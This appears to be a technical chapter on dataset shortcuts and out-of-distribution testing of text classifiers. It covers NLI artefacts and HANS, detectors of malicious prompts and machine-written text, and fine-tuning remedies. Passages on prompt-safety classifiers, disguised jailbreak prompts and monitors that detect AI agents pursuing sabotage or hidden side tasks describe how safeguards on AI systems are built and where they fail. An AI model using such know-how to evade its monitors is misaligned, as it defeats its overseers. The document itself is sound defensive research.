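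Text written by language models contains similar artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could predict labels from hypotheses alone in model-written data, and that they transferred better to other models' data than to SNLI. A developer who adds synthetic complaints to a training set should therefore check whether the generating model's style now predicts the class. Human-written data still has artefacts too. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were the top signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model on SNLI.

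The HANS test, published in 2019, targets shortcuts that use both sentences. It contains pairs on which three simple rules give the wrong answer.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A premise implies any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
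| A premise implies any complete clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the initial weights of the classification head and the order of the examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. On HANS pairs where the first rule gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

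The training data were consistent with more than one rule, and chance determined which one each run learned. Accuracy on ordinary validation data did not show which runs had learned the shortcut, whereas elsewhere it was low enough to make failed runs easy to spot. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the successful and unsuccessful runs lie in separate low-loss regions, so a little more training on the same data is unlikely to turn one kind into the other.

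Better pretraining helps with some shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report a HANS accuracy of 74.5% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa and about 52% for BERT. RoBERTa's advantage did not carry over to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, some of which mention groups such as women or Muslims. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and group, and in the worst combination RoBERTa scored 55.7% and BERT 59.0%.

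### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a classifier's accuracy on a source depends on having trained on that source. The task was to label prompts as malicious or harmless before a language model acts on them. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, which contained about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. The main test merged two closely related datasets, leaving 17, of which six were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless and six contained both.

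A text's label could therefore usually be predicted from its dataset alone. By Fomin's counts, a program that always guessed the most common label in each text's dataset would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for one that always guessed the most common label overall.

Fomin ran each text through a language model, took the vector of internal activations at the end of the user's message, and trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on these vectors. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so this is closer to training a classification head than to full fine-tuning.

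Ordinary cross-validation mixed all the datasets and divided the texts into five parts. Leave-one-source-out testing instead held out each dataset in turn. The AUCs below pool all the held-out predictions.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
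| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports differences of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9. The Llama classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on a separate test set from datasets it had trained on, so a held-out set from the same datasets would not have revealed the problem.

The drop varied greatly between datasets. The next table shows the Llama classifier's accuracy on the six datasets that came with their own test sets. The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of its texts.

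| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Accuracy also dropped sharply on datasets that contain both classes. Excluding one that was 95% malicious, accuracy on these datasets averaged 12.5 points lower in leave-one-source-out testing than in cross-validation, so single-label datasets can't explain the whole gap.

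Fomin trained another classifier to identify each text's source dataset from the activations. It was right for 89.1% of the texts, and a version that used sparse features was right for 96.6%. Sparse features re-express the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in which each number ideally corresponds to one concept.

Fomin then looked for individual features that depended on one dataset. If w is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w(−i) its weight after training without dataset i, the retention score is

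r = min_i w(−i) / w

A score near 1 means that the weight stays about the same whichever dataset is missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 scored below 0.5, and Fomin counts these as shortcuts. The share counted as shortcuts rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Removing all 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

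Seven standard fixes also failed to close the gap. Four of them reweighted or balanced the data. Another, adversarial training, penalised activations that let a second classifier identify the dataset. The seven fixes changed average accuracy on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies the dataset therefore seems to also identify malicious prompts.

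The drop could also have happened because a left-out dataset contained a kind of malicious prompt that no other dataset had. Even a classifier without shortcuts would then miss some of those prompts. When Fomin left out both datasets of plainly harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so having a similar dataset in training mattered.

The pooled AUC could also exaggerate the problem, because it compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and some may give higher scores overall. This effect is probably small, since with sparse features the AUC measured within each mixed dataset averaged 0.867, not far above the pooled 0.838.

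### Detectors of machine-written text

A model can lose accuracy on new sources even if the source does not determine the label. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish human-written text from text written by language models. This plain classifier matched or beat specialised detectors on several benchmarks when it was trained and tested on texts from the same benchmark. On MAGE, which covers ten domains and 27 language models, the larger RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.982. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it detected 80.1% of the machine-written texts.

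The researchers then trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth, for each domain in turn. Every test domain contained equal numbers of human- and machine-written texts. The table shows the two best and the two worst domains by the last measure, and the average of all ten.

| Domain left out | AUC | Machine-written texts found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Forum arguments (CMV) | 0.987 | 86.6% |
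| Scientific writing (SciGen) | 0.953 | 72.0% |
| Short stories (ROCT) | 0.865 | 37.4% |
| News (XSum) | 0.825 | 27.4% |
| Average of ten | 0.934 | 58.8% |

The percentages are rough, because 1% of the 500 human texts in each domain is only five texts.

The detector's probabilities were also badly misleading. Shen and colleagues pooled the 10,000 test texts from the ten domains and counted a prediction as high-confidence if the detector's probability of machine authorship was at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. This included 99.4% of the texts, and the detector was right on only 69% of them, which is close to its overall accuracy.

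Of the about 3,080 wrong answers in the group, 3,019 were human texts that the detector had labelled machine-written, or 60.4% of the 5,000 human texts. Since AUC was still fairly high in most domains, many of the errors came from a cut-off that no longer suited the texts. Correcting the cut-off requires human-written examples from the new domain, and even then the detector would find fewer machine-written texts than before.

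Detection fell further when the whole benchmark changed. A detector trained on peer reviews of scientific papers found 99.9% of machine-written reviews at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 3.4% of the machine-written texts in MAGE. Shen and colleagues did not identify which features the detectors relied on, so it is unclear how much of either drop comes from shortcuts and how much from real differences in how people and models write in different domains.

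### Leaving out one source at a time

Leave-one-source-out testing is the most direct test of whether a classifier works beyond its training sources, but it needs at least two sources for each class. In the fake-news dataset, every real article comes from Reuters, so leaving out Reuters would leave only fake articles to train on. A developer with such a dataset has to find texts from other sources before running the test.

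The developer should report accuracy for each left-out source, and recall for each class if the source contains both. A source with only complaints can reveal missed complaints but not false alarms. The developer can compare each result with accuracy on held-out texts from the same source, after training that included it, to see how much the model gained from that source. As with other splits, the two training sets should be the same size. The developer should also choose the number of epochs and the cut-off without looking at the left-out source.

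A single left-out source may be unrepresentative. Across Fomin's 17 datasets, the Llama classifier's accuracy averaged 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. It detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in one dataset and 42.8% in another, so testing on only one of them would have given a misleading estimate for the other. The result can also depend on the language model. Accuracy on one dataset was 98.9% with Llama and 0% with the smallest Qwen.

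Transfer between Haroon's Urdu datasets depended heavily on which one was used for training. The model trained on the dataset with unequal lengths labelled almost everything in the other dataset fake, but the model trained on the other dataset reached an F1 of 0.771 on the one with unequal lengths. That is well below the 0.929 of a model trained on that dataset, but it shows that some of what the model had learned about fake news transferred.

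Leave-one-source-out testing misses any shortcut that all the sources share. If every complaint in every source came through a web form, the link between forms and complaints would still hold in the left-out source. Texts copied between sources can also hide a problem. About 10.5% of the texts in Fomin's collection had an exact copy in another dataset, and all of these were harmless prompts. A drop in accuracy on the left-out source does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because that source may contain new categories or follow different labelling rules.

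### Predicting the source

A source-identity classifier helps explain a drop in accuracy. It predicts which training source a text came from, but otherwise works like the classifier that tells training texts from validation texts. It needs only the training data, so you can run it before collecting a validation set.

A table of sources against classes should go with it. Easily recognised sources do not help to predict the label if they all have the same proportion of complaints, but if most have only one label, the model can reach a high accuracy by recognising them. In Fomin's data, predicting the label from perfect knowledge of the source alone would give 90% accuracy. The same calculation takes a few minutes for any dataset.

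This test can show that a shortcut is available but not that the model uses it. Sources nearly always differ in topic or style, so high source-classification accuracy is normal. A weak source classifier can also miss marks that a fine-tuned language model would find. And a feature can be a shortcut without helping to identify the source. In SNLI, for example, a single team of crowd workers wrote "nobody" into contradictions throughout the dataset, so a classifier could find no difference between sources.

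### Deleting part of the input

If a classifier can predict the label from a part of the input that should not be enough, the data contain a shortcut. To test for one, researchers can delete the premise in an inference task, or perhaps the article text in a news task, and train on what remains. Verma trained a classifier only on the subject field of the fake-news dataset, and it labelled every test article correctly because the real and fake articles had no subject names in common.

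For complaints, a developer could train one classifier on the sender's address, one on the greeting and signature, and one on the message's length. None should do much better than the majority baseline. With unequal classes, AUC is a better measure than accuracy because a useless feature gives an AUC of about 0.5 whatever the class proportions.

Removing a known mark of the source does not necessarily remove the shortcut. Verma took out the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates, and F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights as well still left an F1 of 0.926, because hundreds of small differences in style were enough to identify the publisher. The deleted words included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in agency reports, and "video" and "getty", which come from web pages and image credits.

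Verma also recommends training on 1% or 2% of the data. Trained on only 543 articles, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.933. A score this high from so little data may indicate a shortcut, but an easy task can produce the same result, so it only justifies further checks.

The deletion test has two versions. Training a new classifier on the remaining part of each text shows how well a model can predict the labels from that part alone. Giving the shortened texts to the finished model shows how that model responds to them, but its answers may change simply because the texts are unlike those it was trained on. Neither version can detect a shortcut that depends on a combination of parts. For example, a hypothesis-only classifier cannot learn the HANS rule about shared words, because its input doesn't include the premise.

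A high score from part of the input can also be legitimate. Verma's classifier reached 0.927 from the headlines alone, but a headline may contain real evidence about an article, so the developer has to decide in advance which parts of the input should be uninformative.

### Making minimal edits

The developer can test the finished model directly with minimal edits, changing a text as little as possible and comparing the predictions before and after. Some edits should change the label, and others should not. The examples below are invented.

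| Original message | Edited message | Correct label | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Order ref: 812. The kettle is broken." | "The kettle is broken." | Complaint both times | The answer changes to "other" |
| "The coat arrived torn." | "The lamp arrived torn." | Complaint both times | The answer changes to "other" |
| "My parcel never came." | "My parcel came." | Changes from complaint to other | The answer stays "complaint" |

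When edits change the label, the best measure is the number of pairs in which the model classifies both versions correctly. A model that ignores the edited words gives both versions the same answer, so it gets one of each pair right and scores 50% on individual texts but zero on pairs.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested which correlations in MNLI a classifier relies on by making edits that keep the label. They used a language model to propose surface features, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and kept 10 that a statistical test linked to a label. They then had GPT-4o remove each feature from sample pairs without changing the meaning, and used a second language model to check the results. They counted a feature as one the classifier uses if removing it lowered the predicted probability of the linked label by more than 3 points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

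BERT used 9 of the 10 features and RoBERTa used 6. Neither used the feature that combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of the linked label were ten times as high when it was present (an odds ratio of 10). So a strong correlation in the training data does not prove that the model relies on it.

On two sets of film reviews, BERT used none of the 13 features that Ravuru and Srivastava could test, which were mostly words that express an opinion. The test shows only that no single word was essential. An edit that keeps the sentiment has to leave or add other words that express it, so BERT may still use such words.

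An edit can change a text's correct label. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label, and in the other 6 a changed prediction might have been right. An edit can also change the length or style of a text as well as the target feature. Ravuru and Srivastava sometimes removed several features at once, so the effect of each one may be smaller than measured. The method also needs a feature that someone can name and a program can detect. It would have identified "Order ref:" but not the diffuse style differences in the fake-news data.

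A developer can also collect real texts that contain the suspected feature but have the other label, instead of editing texts. Shire and Kim (2026) did this in *PIDS-Bench* for detectors of malicious prompts, using harmless texts about computer security. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its ordinary test set wrongly flagged about a third of the 872 harmless texts taken from public collections. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on 600 texts that people had written for the benchmark, but many remained on the texts from public collections. Test examples written in the same style as the added training examples can therefore make a repair look more successful than it is.

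The complaint classifier's recall on familiar products was the same in the held-out and validation sets, so there is no sign of a shortcut that failed across all the later messages. To help explain the 50% accuracy on the new product category, the developer could replace the new product names in the 200 messages with the names of familiar products and classify the messages again. If accuracy rose to about 73%, the level for familiar products, the product names were probably the problem. If it stayed near 50%, the developer could next check the labels and the kinds of fault that customers describe.

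## Fine-tuning choices and remedies for data from new sources

Two classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on a new source. The BERT runs that differed only in their seeds had similar accuracy on MNLI but varied widely on HANS. A developer can't control that variation, but does choose which weights to train and in what order, what the model has to produce, and which texts it trains on. Some of these choices affect accuracy on new sources much more than in-distribution accuracy suggests.

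### Training the head first

A classification head starts with random weights, while the layers below it already compute useful features, the numbers they pass to the head for each text. Full fine-tuning changes both at once. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that the early steps change useful features to fit a head that is still inaccurate, and that these changes affect only the features of inputs like those in the training data.

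For example, suppose the pretrained layers compute one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ measures complaint wording typical of emails and x₂ measures complaint wording typical of chat. The head multiplies this feature by v to get the score. The correct score is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1. All the training texts are emails, so x₂ is zero throughout training.

If only the head trains, v rises from 0 to 1, and a chat complaint with x₂ = 1 correctly gets a score of 1. If all the weights train with a squared loss, v and b₁ both rise until their product is 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so b₁ stops at about 1.27 and v at about 0.79. No training text contains chat wording, so b₂ stays at 1. Emails still get the right score, but the chat complaint now gets 0.79. Starting full fine-tuning with v = 1 avoids this, because there is no training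 error, so b₁ doesn't move.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Their remedy is to train the head alone, which they call linear probing, and then fine-tune the whole model. They tested it on images, using six training datasets and ten test sets whose distributions differed from the training data.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
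|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping earlier did not make full fine-tuning as accurate as training the head alone. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose its stopping point and learning rate by out-of-distribution test accuracy, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the head alone.

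The argument assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the new data differs a lot from the training data. They also tested what happens when each condition fails. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning beat head-only training by 71% to 66% out of distribution. On a test set built to resemble the training data closely, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and head-only training 82.7%.

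### An image study with the opposite result

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compares seven methods on DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and other pictures of the same kinds of object. Models were trained on one style at a time and tested on the others. Full fine-tuning had the highest out-of-distribution accuracy, 73%, and head-only training the lowest, 61%. LoRA and four other light methods came close to full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues had earlier trained on DomainNet sketches and found the opposite ranking, with 79.7% for head-only training and 55.5% for full fine-tuning.

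The difference between the pretrained networks could explain much of this. Li and colleagues used a network pretrained on labelled pictures from ImageNet, and some of their models were then trained on rough doodles. If the network's features for doodles don't separate the classes, a new head trained on those features can't classify the doodles well. Kumar and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to do better in that case.

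Kumar and colleagues' full fine-tuning was also unusually weak on DomainNet. Even on new sketches, it reached only 84.5% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for training the head alone, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images. Some of its out-of-distribution deficit therefore probably came from difficulty learning the task itself.

A less likely explanation is that Li and colleagues report each model's peak out-of-distribution accuracy during training. This favours methods whose accuracy later declines, but Kumar and colleagues gave full fine-tuning the same advantage in their check on early stopping, and it still did worse on average. Li and colleagues' result is evidence against freezing the lower layers, but it provides little evidence about the two-stage remedy because they did not test training the head first.

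### Head-first training on text

Tomihari and Sato (2024) tried the remedy on RoBERTa in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They trained it on 3,000 Amazon reviews to recognise three kinds of sentiment and tested it on three other datasets from BOSS, a benchmark for out-of-distribution text classification. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over five seeds.

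| Method | Amazon (in-distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 83.0 ± 0.0 | 42.7 ± 0.1 | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 56.8 ± 0.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 ± 1.6 | 44.3 ± 1.1 | 52.2 ± 1.8 | 72.5 ± 1.3 |
| Head first, then full | 88.9 ± 1.0 | 45.4 ± 0.8 | 52.0 ± 2.7 | 73.8 ± 1.1 |
| LoRA | 86.1 ± 2.2 | 46.7 ± 1.7 | 55.3 ± 2.9 | 72.9 ± 1.8 |
| Head first, then LoRA | 88.2 ± 2.0 | 43.4 ± 1.5 | 48.8 ± 3.2 | 72.3 ± 1.3 |

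Training the head first changed full fine-tuning's out-of-distribution accuracy by +1.1, −0.2 and +1.3 points, all within about one standard deviation. It seems to have hurt LoRA, whose accuracy fell by 3.3 points on Dynasent and 6.5 on SemEval. Training only the head gave lower accuracy than full fine-tuning on all four datasets, so RoBERTa's frozen features were probably not good enough for this task.

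The remedy kept the features closer to their pretrained values. On Amazon reviews, they moved about a ninth as far as in ordinary full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato attribute this partly to the head's large weights after the first stage. The head computes the scores from the features, so when its weights are larger, a smaller change in the features is enough to produce the same change in the scores. They also used a learning rate ten times lower in the second stage, which must account for some of the difference. Reducing the distortion this much improved accuracy on new sources only slightly.

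Large head weights can also make the model overconfident. On RTE, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 21.7% to 5.5%. Head-first training takes little extra compute and is worth a try with an encoder, but the evidence from text doesn't support expecting the 10-point gain found on images.

### A controlled comparison on unsafe prompts

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared several choices at once while keeping the data and training length the same. They fine-tuned an encoder and a decoder to label prompts to a chatbot as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. Each model had about 400 million weights, and both were pretrained on the same text with the same recipe.

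The encoder had a classification head. The decoder had three versions, which used a classification head, generated the label as a word, or generated the label followed by a one-sentence reason. Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, generated the reasons used in training and was given each prompt's correct label. Alderete and colleagues trained every version both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using 15 seeds, or 9 for the versions with reasons.

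They tested the models on new Aegis prompts and on three other collections. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many disguised to get past safety checks, and ToxicChat contains real users' prompts. For these, the table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the share of harmless but harmful-looking OR-Bench prompts that the model flagged as unsafe, so lower is better. All figures are means and standard deviations over seeds.

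| Model and output | Training | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | LoRA | 82.6 ± 2.0 | 63.8 ± 2.9 | 79.1 ± 4.1 | 37.9 ± 19.6 |
| Encoder, head | Full | 84.6 ± 0.4 | 69.6 ± 3.0 | 82.4 ± 3.8 | 27.1 ± 8.8 |
| Decoder, head | LoRA | 78.0 ± 1.8 | 54.5 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 61.7 ± 15.5 |
| Decoder, head | Full | 80.8 ± 0.9 | 56.5 ± 2.3 | 77.1 ± 4.2 | 53.3 ± 15.0 |
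| Decoder, verdict | LoRA | 78.7 ± 2.0 | 55.7 ± 2.2 | 76.8 ± 3.3 | 66.0 ± 15.3 |
| Decoder, verdict | Full | 81.3 ± 1.3 | 57.7 ± 2.4 | 77.8 ± 5.3 | 45.7 ± 18.5 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7 ± 1.3 | 69.0 ± 3.4 | 84.5 ± 6.2 | 29.1 ± 14.5 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6 ± 1.5 | 68.7 ± 3.7 | 86.3 ± 3.2 | 34.2 ± 12.9 |

The difference between two means over 15 seeds has a standard error of sqrt((s₁² + s₂²)/15), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A difference smaller than about twice this error could easily be due to chance. Because the table contains so many comparisons, differences just above this threshold also deserve little weight.

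The encoder's lead over the decoder with a classification head is much larger than the noise. With full fine-tuning, the lead is 3.9 points on Aegis, 13.1 on WildJailbreak and 5.3 on ToxicChat, and the encoder flagged about half as many harmless prompts as the decoder did. The decoder's results with a classification head and with a written verdict did not differ by more than the noise on any of these tests.

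Adding a reason raised accuracy by 11 to 13 points on WildJailbreak and about 8 on ToxicChat, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. On Aegis, accuracy rose 4.0 points with LoRA, while the 1.3-point gain with full fine-tuning was within the noise. False alarms on OR-Bench fell by 37 points with LoRA and 11.5 with full fine-tuning, but only the LoRA drop exceeded the noise.

The encoder with LoRA and the two decoders that wrote reasons had nearly the same accuracy on Aegis, between 82.6% and 82.7%. On WildJailbreak, the decoders were about 5 points ahead, even though they read only the first 128 tokens of each prompt and the encoder read 256. The 128-token limit cut off most of the disguised harmful prompts. So the training target can matter on new sources even when in-distribution accuracy is nearly the same.

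### Why a reason might help, and how LoRA caught up

The model writes its reason after the verdict, so the reason can't influence the verdict at test time, and any benefit has to come from training. To find the source of the benefit, Alderete and colleagues replaced the reasons in the LoRA decoder's training data.

| What follows the verdict in training | Aegis 2.0 | OR-Bench, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
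| Nothing | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| A reason written for any other prompt | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 29.1% |

The fixed sentence did not improve accuracy, so a longer target was not enough. The model learned the sentence within a few hundred steps, and it then added almost nothing to the loss. Borrowed reasons kept about half of the gain, and the rest seems to require reasons that fit the prompt. The exact proportions are uncertain, partly because the verdict-only decoder gained 1.7 points when Alderete and colleagues halved its learning rate. They did not retune the decoder trained with reasons, so some of its lead may come from poor tuning of the verdict-only decoder.

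The learning rate also explains most of full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA on Aegis. At the rates chosen in advance from earlier work, the fully fine-tuned encoder led by 2.1 points. Alderete and colleagues then tried six rates for each method on a separate validation set. LoRA scored 86.9% at its best rate, 83.6% at the original rate and 68.0% at five times the original rate, while full fine-tuning scored between 83.2% and 86.8% across all six rates. With each method at its best rate, LoRA scored 84.4% on the test set and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The 90% interval for this difference lay well within the 2-point equivalence margin they had set beforehand.

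The out-of-distribution results in the large table are from runs with the original learning rates. The fully fine-tuned encoder's 5.8-point lead on WildJailbreak may therefore also come from the learning rates, so it isn't good evidence that LoRA transfers worse to new sources.

### How well in-distribution accuracy predicts the rest

Across the eight trained versions, mean accuracy on Aegis correlates at 0.89 with mean accuracy on WildJailbreak and at 0.75 with mean accuracy on ToxicChat. This resembles the older ImageNet result, where gains on the original test set carried over to the new one. Among models of similar size trained on the same data, those with higher in-distribution accuracy were usually more accurate on other data too.

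The relation did not hold for Ministral 3, a different kind of model that Alderete and colleagues prompted to do the task without fine-tuning. It scored 76.8% on Aegis, below every trained version, but 77.7% on WildJailbreak, above all of them, and it flagged only 2.6% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. Changing the cut-off would not have fixed the problem for the trained classifiers with a classification head, the best of which had an AUC of 0.77 on WildJailbreak, against 0.90 for Ministral. Ministral is about twenty times larger, and its pretraining data may have included some of these prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Still, a developer who chose between Ministral and a trained classifier by Aegis accuracy would have picked the worse one for disguised attacks.

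In-distribution accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing between candidates with similar scores. In the BOSS results, LoRA ranked fourth of five on Amazon reviews but had the highest average on the other three datasets. In-distribution accuracy can also fail to distinguish runs that differ only in seed. Across seeds, the fully fine-tuned encoder's scores on Aegis had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, while its false-alarm rates on OR-Bench had a standard deviation of 8.8 points.

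A high correlation can be misleading if some of the models have failed. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) found this in *Data Curation Matters*, where they turned tables of census data into text and then into vectors. Many classifiers trained on these vectors predicted a single class for every person, so their accuracy was just the share of that class in each dataset. Such models all land on the same point of a plot of in- against out-of-distribution accuracy.

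For the complaint classifier, a model that always answers "other" would score 90% on the held-out messages and 50% on the validation messages. Suppose four working models score 92%, 93%, 93% and 94% on the held-out messages, and 71%, 73%, 69% and 71% on the validation messages. The correlation between their two sets of scores is zero. Adding four failed runs that always answer "other" raises it to 0.94, but this higher correlation doesn't help in choosing among the working models. The remedy is to remove single-class models before calculating the correlation, and to plot macro-F1 as well as accuracy.

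### More sources and data from related tasks

Adding sources helps most when it breaks the link between source and label. In the invented dataset where all 500 complaints came through a web form and all 500 other messages came through chat, the form's "Order ref:" mark predicted the label perfectly. If the company adds 100 complaints sent by chat and 100 other messages sent through the form, a rule based on that mark gets 200 of the 1,200 messages wrong, so the model has to learn something else to classify those 200 correctly.

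The shortcut is weaker but still there. At the start of training, the push on "Order ref:" falls only from 250 to (500 − 100) × 0.5 = 200. The push would disappear only if complaints made up the same share of messages in both channels. Adding ten sources with one label each would therefore weaken the shortcut less than adding one source with both labels.

New sources can also supply kinds of text that the old ones lack. In the malicious-prompt study, for example, accuracy on two datasets of harmful requests fell sharply when both were left out of training. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, a developer can train models on the same total number of texts from one, two and four sources, then test each model on a source that none of them trained on.

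If labelled texts for the target task are scarce, data from a related task may help. Martin and Roger wanted to detect AI agents doing something their users had not asked for, such as sabotage or a hidden side task. They fine-tuned Qwen3 on conversations labelled for whether the user sought help with cyber attacks. This gave 75% of the improvement from training on the target task, without any training on agents' transcripts. The cyber data transferred better than the other datasets they tried, which included ones on chemical weapons and film reviews.

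They then combined the two kinds of data. Performance was still improving when cyber conversations outnumbered the agents' transcripts by 14 to 1, although one might expect such an imbalanced mixture to produce a classifier that only detects cyber attacks. Rewording the question or changing the answers from "0" and "1" to "yes" and "no" did not affect the trained model's performance.

Martin and Roger chose the learning rate that scored best on the target task's test set when they trained on the target task. This makes the scores somewhat optimistic, but it favoured direct training, so the 75% is if anything an underestimate. A bigger limitation is that each of Qwen3's training examples included a prompt with the question for its own task. A model with a classification head gets no such question, so the related texts must fit the same classes. Even with a prompt, the model may apply the old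 rule to the new task, as it did when it kept flagging harmful conversations after the question changed.

### Group-robust training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well while failing on a small group of texts. Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L_g for the average loss in group g. In practice, training keeps increasing the emphasis on the groups with the highest losses. In the enlarged complaint dataset, the groups would be the four combinations of class and channel, with 500, 500, 100 and 100 messages. A model that relies on "Order ref:" gets 83% of messages right overall but none in the two small groups, so training would concentrate on those groups.

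Weighting the groups requires a known source for every training text and some examples in every group. Two of the four groups in the original dataset were empty, so no weighting could have helped. Like class weights, group weights also lose their effect once the model fits every training example. Strong regularisation or early stopping can leave some training loss for the weights to act on, but a large model can still memorise 100 messages more easily than it learns a general rule from them.

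The evidence does not justify making this a default. Reweighting and balancing failed to close the gap in the malicious-prompt study. Mattioli and colleagues note that related methods, which train for the worst plausible mix of data, often do poorly on real tabular data. A variation that takes less compute is to keep the lower layers fixed and retrain only the head on equal numbers of examples from each group. This is worth trying if a new head fitted to the new source does well on that source.

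### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging tries to keep some of the pretrained model's breadth by mixing its weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

A weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models' weights, with α as the fine-tuned model's share, gives the fine-tuned model at α = 1 and the original at α = 0. Kumar and colleagues mention work on images in which such averaging reduced the tradeoff between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The average is especially simple to compute for LoRA, because multiplying the added matrix product BA by α produces it without further training.

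Averaging the original model with the fine-tuned one requires an original that can already do the task to some extent. This excludes BERT with a random head, but not a decoder that can answer a prompt. With head-first training, a developer could instead average the final model with the one from the end of the first stage, which has a working head on top of the original layers. This would need testing on text before use.

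Averaging weights also requires the two models to be compatible. It is plausible when one model was made by training the other a little further. It is riskier when the models come from separate fine-tuning runs, because the BERT runs that succeeded and failed on HANS lie in different low-loss regions, and the average of two such models may perform worse than either. Plotting validation accuracy at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would show whether this happens, and takes only five evaluations.

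### Choosing a model without using up the test set

Every remedy adds settings, and anyone who tries many settings will find some that look good by luck. Alderete and colleagues had this problem when they first searched for LoRA's learning rate on the test set. The best of five rates gained 1.34 points over the original, but choosing the best of five on the test set could have gained 1.03 points by chance. They then repeated the search on validation data and ran the same search for full fine-tuning.

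A developer who has no labelled texts from the new source has to choose the checkpoint and settings using in-distribution validation data. Kumar and colleagues did this for their main results and used the out-of-distribution sets only for testing. If several sources are available, the developer can use one to choose the model and another for the final test. A model chosen on texts from the new source may suit that source better, but its score there no longer estimates how it would do on unseen sources. The peak accuracies in the 2025 image study have this problem.

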